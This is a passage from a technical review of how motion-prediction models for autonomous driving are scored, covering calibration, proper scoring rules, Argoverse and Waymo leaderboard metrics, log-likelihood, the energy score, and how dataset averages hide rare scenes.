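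The 10% threshold comes from the chosen costs. If the cost of a turn were set at 1,000 units, the planner should slow down whenever the probability of a turn is above 0.1%, and it would do so with both predictors. A predictor would then need to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.5%. This ability is much harder to check, since only about five cars would turn in 10,000 encounters at 0.05%.

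### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of all the cars it gives a 5% chance of turning, about 5% should turn. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives an example for forecasts with a region of uncertainty: if a system claims 90% confidence, the true future should lie inside the region 90% of the time.

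To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average probability with the observed frequency. A plot of one against the other is a reliability curve. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) lists among the measures for trajectory forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − c_b|

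Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, n is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and c_b is the average stated probability.

Say a predictor forecasts whether each of 1,000 oncoming cars will turn. It gives 800 of them a 5% chance, and 64 (8%) turn. It gives the other 200 a 50% chance, and 80 (40%) turn. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044.

A predictor with a low ECE can be less useful than one with a higher ECE. In the same 1,000 encounters, 144 cars turned, so a second predictor that gave every car a 14.4% chance of turning would have an ECE of zero. With the costs above, the planner would slow down for every car, at a cost of 1 unit each. With the first predictor, it would slow down for 200 cars and keep its speed for 800, at an average cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 units. The first predictor gives the better result because it separates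 likely turns from unlikely ones.

Applying ECE to modes also requires deciding when a mode "happens". If the mode closest to the truth counts, one of the six always happens, even when all six end 10 m away. If any mode that ends within 2 m of the truth counts, several may happen at once, or none. Calibration errors calculated with different definitions can't be compared.

### Proper scoring rules

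A proper scoring rule measures calibration and the ability to separate cases in one number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest weather forecaster could not play. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecast P when y happens, and S(P, Q) its average when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

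S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q then expects the lowest penalty from reporting Q.

For a yes-or-no event, Brier's penalty for a stated probability x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through the example of a belief of 0.6. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and any other report has a higher one (0.33 for a report of 0.9, for instance). Without the squares, the rule is improper, because the honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.48, while a report of 1 would have one of only 0.40.

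In the example of the 1,000 cars, the average Brier penalty is 0.110 for the predictor that separates the two groups and 0.123 for the one that always gives 14.4%. The first predictor also gives the planner lower costs, although the second has the lower ECE. However, Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule still has to suit the application.

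### Argoverse's brier-minFDE

Wilson and colleagues sorted the Argoverse 2 leaderboard by brier-minFDE, which does take the probabilities into account. *LANet* (2025), which reports results on that benchmark, defines it as

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the mode that ends closest to the truth. If the oncoming car turns, a predictor that gave its turn mode 5% gets an extra 0.90, and one that gave it 50% gets an extra 0.25.

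Rahmani and colleagues describe the score as a joint evaluation of displacement and probability calibration, and *Foresight in Motion* (2025) values Argoverse's "Brier score" for its use in planning. But the added term is only part of the Brier score. The full version for several outcomes, as in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), is

Brier score = (1 − pᵢ)² + Σ pⱼ², with the sum running over every outcome j other than i

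where i is the outcome that happened. Argoverse leaves out the sum. With two modes this makes no difference to the best report, because pⱼ is then 1 − pᵢ and the two parts are equal. With three or more modes, the shortened term is improper.

The following calculation shows this. Suppose there are three modes, each possible outcome matches one of them exactly, and the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance part is then always zero. An honest report gets an average of

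0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.324

Here is the comparison with a report that sets the third mode to zero:

| Reported probabilities | Average of (1 − p)² | Average full Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (honest) | 0.324 | 0.540 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.300 | 0.556 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the dishonest report scores better under Argoverse's term, while the honest one scores better under the full Brier score. The best possible report under Argoverse's term is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Slightly raising a mode's probability p lowers the penalty at a rate of 2(1 − p), but only in cases where that mode is closest. Starting from the honest report, the average rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for the first mode and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the third, so moving probability from the third mode to the first lowers the average score.

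The effect is larger with six modes. Suppose five equally likely modes go straight and the sixth turns left. By the same calculation, if the true probability of the turn is below about 14%, the predictor gets its lowest expected score by reporting zero for the turn. A planner that should slow down when the chance of a turn reaches 10% would then keep its speed for a car with a 12% chance of turning.

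The gain from this misreport is less than 0.01, equivalent to less than a centimetre of minFDE, and there is no evidence here that entrants do it deliberately. The leading models also learn their probabilities in other ways. Knoche and colleagues note that DONUT, for example, trains its mode probabilities on log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. The flaw is more likely to matter when researchers use brier-minFDE to choose between versions of a model, or adjust the probabilities after training.

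Even without misreporting, it is hard to learn much about probabilities from the leaderboard. Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE leaves an average of (1 − p)², which is 0.56 for BANet, the 2022 winner, 0.63 for DONUT and 0.67 for DeMo. A predictor that gave every mode a probability of 1/6 would get 0.69. DONUT's lead over BANet comes entirely from smaller distances, but its probabilities may not be worse. If a predictor places three modes close together in the same lane, none of them is very likely to be the closest, so p is low even when the predictor is right about the lane. The average (1 − p)² therefore depends on how a predictor divides a manoeuvre into modes as well as on the probability it gives the manoeuvre.

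### Waymo's mAP and soft mAP

Waymo's main score comes from object detection, where a program finds objects in images and assigns each a confidence. Waymo sorts the agents into eight buckets by their actual motion: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn. Within each bucket, the scoring program marks a mode as a hit if it ends inside the window around the true position. If an agent has several hits, only the one with the highest confidence counts as a true positive. The others count as false positives in mAP, while soft mAP ignores them.

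The program then puts all the modes in the bucket into one list, from the highest confidence to the lowest, and moves down it. At each row it computes the precision, which is the share of modes so far that are true positives, and the recall, which is the share of agents for which it has found a hit. Take a bucket with two cars that both turned left:

| Confidence | Mode | Hit | Precision so far | Recall so far |
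|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | first car turns left | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | second car goes straight | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | second car turns left | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 0.2 | first car goes straight | no | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 0.1 | second car turns right | no | 2/5 | 2/2 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. At each level of recall, the program takes the highest precision at that level or beyond, so the first half of the curve has a height of 1 and the second half a height of 2/3. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. Averaging over the buckets gives the mAP for one type of agent at one evaluation time. The leaderboard uses soft mAP averaged over agent types and the evaluation times of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

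The confidences affect this result only through the order of the list, so applying any increasing function to all of them leaves the score unchanged. For example, raising every confidence in the table to the fourth power still gives an average precision of 0.83. But if the planner then rescales each car's confidences to add up to one, the second car's left turn falls from 30% to about 6%. With the costs used earlier, the planner would have slowed down before the change but would keep its speed after it. Waymo states in its rules that only the relative ranking matters and that the confidences need not sum to one. It repeats this in the rules for its *Interaction Prediction* challenge, where each mode covers two agents together and entries are also ranked by soft mAP.

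The ranking does contain some information about confidence. If a predictor gives its wrong modes higher confidence than its right ones, false positives move up the list and the score falls. The score therefore tests whether more confident forecasts are more reliable, but not whether forecasts given a 30% probability come true 30% of the time. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses mAP to judge "confidence calibration", although a ranking can't establish that probabilities are calibrated.

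The score also depends little on the lowest-ranked modes. Knoche and colleagues found that their program sometimes placed a spare mode on an isolated, unlikely endpoint, with little effect on soft mAP because the mode's confidence was low. A planner that keeps clear of every mode might still brake for that mode.

### Log-likelihood

Some forecasts give a probability density, which says how likely the agent is to be near each point. Such a forecast can be scored by the density it assigned to what really happened. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

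NLL = −log p(y)

For a predictor with K modes, a common form is

NLL = −log Σ πₖ · pₖ(y(1)) · pₖ(y(2)) · … · pₖ(y(T)), with the sum running over k = 1, …, K

where πₖ is the probability of mode k and pₖ(y(t)) is the density that mode k gives to the true position at step t. Waghmare and Ziegel include the logarithmic score among their examples of strictly proper rules.

If the straight and left-turn modes are far apart and equally precise, the part of the NLL that comes from the mode probabilities can be computed separately. When 5% of cars turn, this part averages −0.05 × ln 0.05 − 0.95 × ln 0.95 = 0.20 for a predictor that assigns a 5% probability to the turn, and 0.69 for one that assigns 50%. When half the cars turn, the averages are 1.52 and 0.69, so the predictor with the correct probability gets the lower average in both cases.

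Weighting displacement by probability doesn't have this property. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* competition originally used a confidence-weighted ADE, which multiplies each mode's error by its stated confidence and adds up the results. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance of going straight and endpoints 20 m apart, a forecast that states the true probabilities has an expected weighted final error of 9.6 m, while one that gives going straight a probability of 100% has an expected error of only 8 m. Yandex replaced the weighted ADE with a corrected form of NLL, citing "poor modelling of multi-modality".

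NLL gives an infinite penalty to a predictor that assigned zero density to what happened, so a few strange recordings can dominate an average. Very precise forecasts of easy cases can dominate it too. If a bell-shaped forecast for a parked car is centred on the right spot, narrowing its standard deviation from 1 m to 10 cm in both directions improves the NLL by 4.6 at every time step. When the oncoming car turns, having given the turn a probability of 50% instead of 5% improves the NLL by only 2.3. A predictor could therefore gain more from parked cars than from turning ones. NLL also requires a density, which six trajectories alone don't provide. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) point out in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* that log-likelihood, like displacement error, doesn't account for the planning task.

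Mohamed and colleagues (2022) proposed a related measure in *Social-Implicit*, for predictors that draw their forecasts at random. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the draws and measure how far the truth lies from it, using the Mahalanobis distance. For a single bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this is

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

which counts distance in units of the forecast's own spread. An error of 2 m is large for a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and small for one with 4 m. Unlike minADE, the measure takes all the draws into account. However, doubling the spread halves d, so a predictor could improve its score just by being vaguer. Mohamed and colleagues therefore report a second number for the size of the spread. Log-likelihood contains both parts already: for a bell curve it is d²/2 plus a term that grows with the spread, plus a constant. With two separate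 numbers, there is no fixed way to rank a predictor with a smaller distance and a wider spread against one with the opposite.

### The energy score

The energy score needs only random draws from a forecast, not a density. Let X and X′ be two independent draws and y the true path. The score is

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ · E‖X − X′‖

where E is the average over the draws. The first term is the average distance from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster who is honestly unsure doesn't do worse than one who bets everything on a single path.

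For the oncoming car, suppose again that the two possible endpoints are 20 m apart. Let p be the true probability of a turn and q the forecast probability. The expected energy score is then 20 × (p − 2pq + q²) metres, which is smallest when q = p. The expression in brackets is the expected yes-or-no Brier score, so in this simple case the expected energy score is the expected Brier score times the distance between the endpoints. If the true probability is 5%, the expected energy score is 0.95 m for a forecast of 5% and 5 m for a forecast of 50%.

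Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, recommend the energy score as a replacement for the best-of-N scores, which they prove are not strictly proper in general. Their proof uses a yes-or-no outcome and K random draws from the forecast. With one draw, the forecast that scores best gives the more likely outcome a probability of 100%. With two, it matches the true probability. With three or more, it lies between the true probability and 50%, and it approaches 50% as K grows.

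The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. The error is zero unless all K draws miss, so the expected error is proportional to p(1 − q)ᴷ + (1 − p)qᴷ. This is smallest when

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K − 1))

For a turn with a true probability of 5% and six draws, the best q is about 36%. If the endpoints are 20 m apart, raising q from 5% to 36% lowers the expected minFDE from 0.74 m to 0.11 m. The distortion is stronger here than under the square-root result because, with only two possible endpoints, extra draws at the same endpoint don't reduce the error further.

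Ordinary ADE, averaged over all the draws, has the opposite fault and can reward too little spread. Shahroudi and colleagues show that if the true positions follow a bell curve, a forecast with no spread has a lower expected error than the true distribution, by a factor of √2.

Another test increased the number of draws into the tens of thousands. The true outcomes followed a bell curve, and the forecasts included some that were far too wide and one with the wrong centre. As the number of draws grew, minFDE approached zero for every forecast that covered the possible outcomes, while the energy score still distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

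In their test on real data, Shahroudi and colleagues drew forecasts from three published models of pedestrian movement, using three methods for each: at random, with more evenly spread random numbers, and with NPSN, a small network trained to select the draws. The table gives minADE and then the energy score, averaged over five sets of recordings. The energy scores are larger because they measure distance over the whole path at once.

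| Model | Random draws | Evenly spread draws | NPSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

SGCN with NPSN is clearly the best combination by minADE, but by the energy score it ties with SGCN using evenly spread draws. Evenly spread draws do better on three of the five sets, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, so it is safer to conclude that NPSN's large advantage in minADE disappears under the energy score than that evenly spread draws are better. For PECNet, NPSN is best on both scores.

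The energy score also has the advantage that it can treat a path as a whole. In a small constructed example from the same work, two forecasts both got 0.250 when the researchers scored each moment separately, but 0.297 and 0.703 when they scored complete paths.

The energy score is not very sensitive to some errors. *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, an earlier workshop paper by Shahroudi and Kull, uses artificial data to compare a correct forecast with one that is too narrow. With 300 draws, the energy scores at the last step were 0.105 and 0.107, a difference of about 2%. The best-of-N error was twice as large for the narrow forecast, 0.008 against 0.004. But increasing the draws from 50 to 300 cut the best-of-N error for the correct forecast by four fifths and barely changed its energy score.

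Shahroudi and colleagues also note that the computation grows with the square of the number of draws, and that the score's behaviour with few draws needs more study. Few draws can make the score improper. Their formula averages the spread over all K² pairs, including each draw paired with itself, so the estimated spread is on average only (K − 1)/K of the true value. With six random draws and two possible endpoints, a predictor then scores best on average by giving zero probability to any turn whose true probability is below 1/12, or about 8%. Dividing by K(K − 1) instead removes this bias. A predictor that submits six modes with probabilities could also avoid random draws by weighting each mode by its probability.

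Finally, the energy score weights an error in a probability by the distance between the possible outcomes, regardless of how dangerous they are. If an oncoming car may drift 4 m into the ego vehicle's lane, an error in the probability of that drift counts a fifth as much as the same error for a turn that ends 20 m from where the car would otherwise be.

### How well calibrated current predictors are

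*Trends in Motion Prediction* (2025) found that calibration had received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in motion prediction. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, notes that the probabilities of most predictors with several modes are tested only indirectly, through best-of-K error or measures of diversity.

Knoche and colleagues provide indirect evidence on two driving predictors, MTR and QCNet, by applying their minFDE-based choice of endpoints to each. This should lower the measured minFDE if the predicted distribution is accurate. It did so for every version of MTR they tried, but for one version of QCNet the error rose from 1.34 m to 2.96 m. They attribute the increase to the shape of QCNet's uncertainty, which is aligned with the direction the car was last facing. That alignment is wrong once the car follows a curve, and QCNet seems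 to compensate with a wider, rounder spread. The increase shows that QCNet's distribution is wrong, but it doesn't measure the calibration error of the mode probabilities.

Direct measurements exist for simpler tasks. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10% for one model that predicts lane changes and below 6% for another. Both models are much simpler than the neural networks on the leaderboards, and the paper suggests that this simplicity explains the fairly small errors. It also tests methods that correct the probabilities after training, such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. The corrections did not reduce the models' accuracy.

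Correcting a predictor's confidences with a rising curve would barely change its place on Waymo's leaderboard, which ranks by soft mAP. The curve keeps the confidences in the same order, apart from ties, so soft mAP stays the same.

Well-calibrated mode probabilities may still lead to poor estimates of risk. *CoSel* (2026), a driving system that can also use detections from roadside sensors and plans shared by others, was tested on 5,962 frames from two simulated towns. The calibration error of its mode probabilities was 0.008 to 0.013. The researchers then tried 15 constant-speed paths for the ego vehicle in each frame and compared the predicted risk of hitting another agent with how often the path touched one. The error in predicted risk was 0.073 to 0.079, at least five times as large.

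The predicted risks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With detections from both the ego vehicle and the roadside sensors, 24% of paths with a predicted risk of 0.35 led to contact, as did 57% of those with a predicted risk of 0.75, so a planner would often brake more than necessary. But some paths with a predicted risk of zero also led to contact: 7.1% with the ego vehicle's detections alone, and 2.9% when the roadside sensors' detections were added. The drop suggests that many of these contacts involved agents the ego vehicle had not detected. Adjusting mode probabilities can't help in those cases, because an undetected agent has no forecast to adjust.

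A calibration error calculated over all cases can also hide mistakes that cancel out. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction*, current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar situations and underestimate it in new ones. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 oncoming cars a 9% chance of turning. Of the 900 cars at familiar junctions, 7% turn, and of the 100 at unusual ones, 27% do. In total, 90 of the 1,000 cars turn, which is 9%, so the calibration error is zero. A planner that slows down only when the predicted chance of a turn is at least 10% would keep its speed at every junction, including the unusual ones, where 27% of the cars turn across its path.

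## How dataset averages hide rare scenes

Displacement scores are averages over a whole dataset, so a few unusual scenes hardly affect them. If a predictor is 10 m off for one agent in every thousand, those errors add only 1 cm to its mean error. Reducing the error by 2 cm for each of the other 999 agents would improve the score more than eliminating the 10 m errors.

A predictor can get worse at rare cases and still move up a leaderboard. Suppose one agent in a thousand is an oncoming car that turns left without slowing down. Predictor A has a final error of 11 m for that car and 1 m for every other agent, so its mean is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 11 = 1.010 m. Predictor B has a final error of 21 m for the turning car and 0.98 m for the others, so its mean is 1.000 m. B ranks higher because its mean is 1 cm lower. Both have the same miss rate, because each misses only the turning car.

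### Which scenes the benchmarks contain

The main benchmarks use selected scenes to reduce this problem. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues used a program to score every track in a test fleet's recordings by agent type, motion, map complexity, surrounding agents and relation to the ego vehicle. In each scene, the agent with the highest-scoring fully visible track became the main one to forecast. They wanted to encourage safety in rare events instead of good performance on "easy miles". An older predictor called WIMP missed more often in scenes with higher scores, so the program does find harder cases.

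*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo's team queried a database for lane changes, merges, unprotected turns and similar encounters. They searched a collection of recordings far larger than the dataset they published. In each scene, they chose up to eight agents to score, favouring those that did not drive straight or keep a constant velocity.

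Many easy cases remain. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted several datasets to one format and compared their vehicle tracks. Between 54% and 68% of the tracks in Waymo's dataset, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes were straight. A car that brakes hard in its lane also counts as straight, so the researchers added a second measure, "Kalman difficulty", which is the final error of a Kalman filter, a simple method that extends the agent's past motion in a line. This error was below 10 m for about 24% of the tracks in Waymo's dataset, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

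Selecting which agents to score can also remove cases that matter. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) found that the agents Waymo scores make up about 7% of the tracks in its dataset. In 53% of all tracks the agent never moves, and in another 18% it is still at first and then moves. Among the scored tracks, these shares fall to about 0.1% and 0.08%. Leaving out parked cars makes sense, but the second group also includes cases like an oncoming car that has stopped in the junction and is waiting to turn left, and the benchmark scores almost none of these.

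### The constant-velocity baseline

A model that assumes each pedestrian will keep the speed and direction of their last step can't forecast turns, yet it once had the lowest average error on the standard pedestrian benchmarks. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared this constant-velocity model with neural networks on five recorded scenes. Each network was trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, with forecasts covering 4.8 seconds.

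Social GAN's score counts only the closest of 20 forecasts, so Schöller and colleagues also made a version of the constant-velocity model that forecasts 20 straight lines, each turned by a random angle (with a standard deviation of 25°). The table gives the ADE in metres. RED, a recurrent network, had the lowest average error of the networks that made one forecast.

| Scene | Constant velocity | RED | Constant velocity, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 |
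|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The baseline had a lower average error than both RED and Social GAN, but nearly all of its lead over RED comes from the Hotel scene. Social GAN had a lower error than the baseline in three of the five scenes but a higher average. Most people in the Hotel recording walk at right angles to the main direction of movement in the other scenes. Schöller and colleagues argue that the networks had learned the typical directions of their training scenes, which made their predictions worse in the Hotel scene.

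Later results for pedestrians are mixed. On the pedestrians that Waymo scores, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues measured an ADE of 0.63 m for constant velocity and 0.55 m for a recurrent network, each making a single forecast. In the Tartu tests by Zabolotnii and colleagues, no learned model beat constant velocity when limited to a single forecast, though those models too were in unfamiliar surroundings.

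For vehicles, the baseline is no longer competitive. In the same tests on Waymo's data, its error was 3.89 m, compared with 2.03 m for the recurrent network. Part of the difference between pedestrians and vehicles arises because Waymo deliberately favours agents that break the constant-velocity assumption when it chooses scenes. On the vehicles that Waymo does not score, the baseline's error was only 0.64 m.

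### Scores broken down by scenario

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues wanted to know whether the model with the best average was also the best in each kind of situation. They labelled the tracks in Waymo's dataset by type of movement and by how long the agent had been visible, and compared three models. The first was constant velocity. The second was an LSTM, a recurrent network that received only the agent's own history. The third was MotionCNN, which also used the map and the other agents and had come third in Waymo's 2021 challenge. MotionCNN made six forecasts, of which only the closest counted, while the others made one. These are the average errors for vehicles, in metres:

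| Vehicles | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by Waymo | 3.89 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Not scored by Waymo | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Straight path | 2.87 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Path not straight | 2.75 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| Moving, then stops | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Still, then moves | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Still throughout | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| First seen 0.1 s before the forecast | 1.32 | 1.45 | 2.75 |

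MotionCNN is clearly the best on the vehicles that Waymo scores for its leaderboard, but the worst on the others, even with six attempts. It also tends to forecast that parked cars will move. The cause is probably its training rather than its design, because it learned only from the tracks that Waymo scores, whereas the LSTM learned from all of them. An ego vehicle has to forecast both kinds of agent and has no way to identify in advance which ones a benchmark would have scored.

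The row for cars that are still and then move shows a limit of this approach. Constant velocity has the lowest error there, even though it predicts that all of these cars will stay still. Cars that have just started moving cover little distance, so the wrong forecast adds little error. If an oncoming car were waiting to turn left, a planner that relied on this model would get no warning before the car moved. Sorting the scenes shows where a model's errors are, but the score within each group still measures only distance.

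In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one predictor, AgentFormer, on 9,041 test cases from nuScenes. They divided the cases by whether there was a map, by the number of agents, and by whether the road was straight or curved. With a map, AgentFormer's ADE was 1.82 m on straight roads and 2.26 m on curved ones. The overall figure was 1.86 m, which implies that curves made up only about a tenth of the cases, so a reader who saw only the average would learn almost nothing about the error on curves.

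Liu and colleagues aimed to measure how nearby and distant agents affect a forecast, but their tables cover only the number of agents, not their distance. The ADE was 2.07 m with one agent in the scene and 1.82 m with nine or more. Cars in dense traffic often drive slowly, which leaves less room for displacement error, so the lower ADE doesn't show that busy scenes are safer. An error may also have worse consequences when other agents are close. Liu and colleagues also identified two scenes at complex junctions where AgentFormer's forecasts included collisions, even with a map. They propose counting a model as safe only if it does well under all three divisions, but they don't say how low the error must be.

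### Unfamiliar cities and missing cars

Most benchmarks take their training and test scenes from the same recordings, so situations that are rare in one city but common in another may barely affect the score. Feng and colleagues trained predictors on one dataset and tested them on others, keeping the history length, prediction horizon and map format the same. The table gives the brier-minFDE of MTR, which won Waymo's 2022 challenge.

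| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Prediction errors are much higher on a dataset the predictor wasn't trained on. On Argoverse 2, training on Waymo's data instead of Argoverse's own raises one predictor's error score from 2.08 to 3.63, even though Waymo's set has ten times as many tracks. Two other predictors showed the same pattern. Waymo's data gave the best average even when Feng and colleagues trained another predictor, AutoBot, on 30,000 tracks from each dataset, so the amount of data isn't the only factor.

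Differences in how each company tracks and labels agents may explain some of the increase, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan. AutoBot scored 2.2 in Boston after training there and 2.7 after training in Pittsburgh. In Pittsburgh, it scored 2.4 after training there and 4.9 after training in Singapore. People in Singapore drive on the left, so cars there cross oncoming traffic when they turn right.

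Training on all three datasets improved MTR's average score on nuScenes by 0.59, but the average doesn't show how uneven the gain was. The score improved from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight tracks, while it got slightly worse on stationary vehicles. In the most difficult group, where the Kalman filter was off by 50 to 100 m, the score barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20.

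Researchers can also test a predictor by changing a scene in a way that shouldn't affect its forecast. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each recording in Waymo's validation set and mark every agent that influenced how the recording vehicle drove. An agent counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of agents met that standard. The researchers deleted the rest and had several predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path again.

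Removing the irrelevant agents raised the average minADE of a predictor called MultiPath++ by only about 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But the average change per scene, ignoring its direction, was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Errors fell in 43% of the scenes, which offset most of the increases in the others. Averaged over all scenes, the increases came to about 8 cm and the decreases to about 6 cm. The change was below 0.1 m in most scenes, but in a few it was more than 1 m, and sometimes as much as 8 m. In one scene, removing the irrelevant agents made another predictor, SceneTransformer, stop predicting the right turn that the vehicle actually made.

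Across all the predictors, the change per scene was 25% to 38% of the original error, and the most accurate predictor was not always the most stable relative to its error. Deleting 87% of the agents creates unusually empty scenes, which were rare in the training data, and Roelofs and colleagues consider this a possible cause of the instability. When they deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m. Much of the instability may therefore come from the emptiness of the scenes and not from reliance on any particular irrelevant car, but a predictor has to work on empty streets too.

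### Giving rare manoeuvres more weight

The simplest remedy is to average within each type of manoeuvre and then across the types. Waymo's mAP does this with eight path shapes, which Ettinger and colleagues chose so that rare behaviour such as U-turns would count. If 60% of agents go straight and 5% turn left, this method makes each left turn count twelve times as much as each straight path.

This can distort forecasts when the groups depend on what the agent did. Suppose that 5% of oncoming cars turn left and the predictor can't tell which ones will. The honest forecast is 5% for each car, and the ordinary Brier penalty is lowest for that forecast. But if a benchmark averages the penalty separately over cars that turned and cars that went straight, and gives both averages equal weight, the score for a stated probability x is

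½ · (1 − x)² + ½ · x²

This is smallest when x is 50%. A planner that slows down when x is above 10% would then slow down for every oncoming car. To avoid this, researchers can sort scenes by facts known when the forecast is made, such as whether the car is at a junction or has only just come into view. Path shape and Kalman difficulty don't qualify, because they depend on the recorded future.

Researchers also disagree about which groups matter, and each added distinction divides the data further. Feng and colleagues point out that Waymo's trajectory shapes don't separate accelerating cars from braking ones. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues would also consider the agent's position, since a mistake about a pedestrian in front of the ego vehicle matters more than one about a pedestrian behind it.

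Averages over a small number of scenes are unreliable. Argoverse 2 has about 25,000 test scenes, so a manoeuvre that occurs in 0.1% of them gives 25 cases. If the errors in those cases have a standard deviation of 4 m, the standard error of their mean is 4/√25 = 0.8 m. If the standard deviation over the full set is 2 m, the standard error is about 1.3 cm. Testing two predictors on the same 25 cases makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of a few centimetres would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

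For example, *X-TRACK* (2025) used two sets of highway recordings in which most drivers kept their lane. It therefore took equal numbers of each type of manoeuvre, which greatly reduced the number of usable cases in one set. *RoCA* (2025), which tests an ego vehicle's planned path, omits the collision rate for rare manoeuvres because there are too few of them for a stable figure.

### Measuring the largest errors

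Researchers can also look at the largest errors without sorting scenes by type. A common measure is a high quantile, such as the error that only one case in a thousand exceeds. Another is the average error over the hardest 1% of cases.

The second measure depends on how researchers choose the hardest cases. Some of a model's worst errors are bad luck that an equally good model wouldn't repeat. If researchers choose the cases by an old model's errors, a new model will tend to look better on them even if it is no better overall. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* tested an addition to three existing predictors and ranked the scenes by the original predictors' errors. The addition made almost no difference in the easiest 60% to 70% of scenes, but in the worst tenth the gain was 8.9 to 18.7 times the average gain across all scenes. Some of the gain in the worst tenth could be due to this way of choosing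 scenes.

*SAIL* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking each model's own errors and averaging the worst 1% to 5%. But each model may then be scored on different scenes, so the comparison doesn't show which one handles a given situation better. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports both kinds of measure for a method that generates extra training scenes similar to those where a predictor does poorly. In an initial check of whether the network could learn such cases at all, the average minADE fell by 27%, from 0.374 m to 0.272 m. The error on the hardest 1% of cases, as chosen by the original model's errors, fell from 7.38 m to 2.29 m, and the error that one case in a thousand exceeds fell from 10.04 m to 3.02 m. Both tail measures fell by about 70%, so using the original model to choose the hardest cases explains little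 of the improvement here.

Faulty recordings can also produce very large errors. In the tests by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, the largest vehicle error 1.1 seconds ahead was between 65 m and 73 m for all three models. A car's speed would have to differ from the forecast by more than 200 km/h to produce an error that large, so the likely cause is a tracking fault. A few such faults hardly change the mean over a large dataset, but they can determine the maximum and affect a very high quantile.

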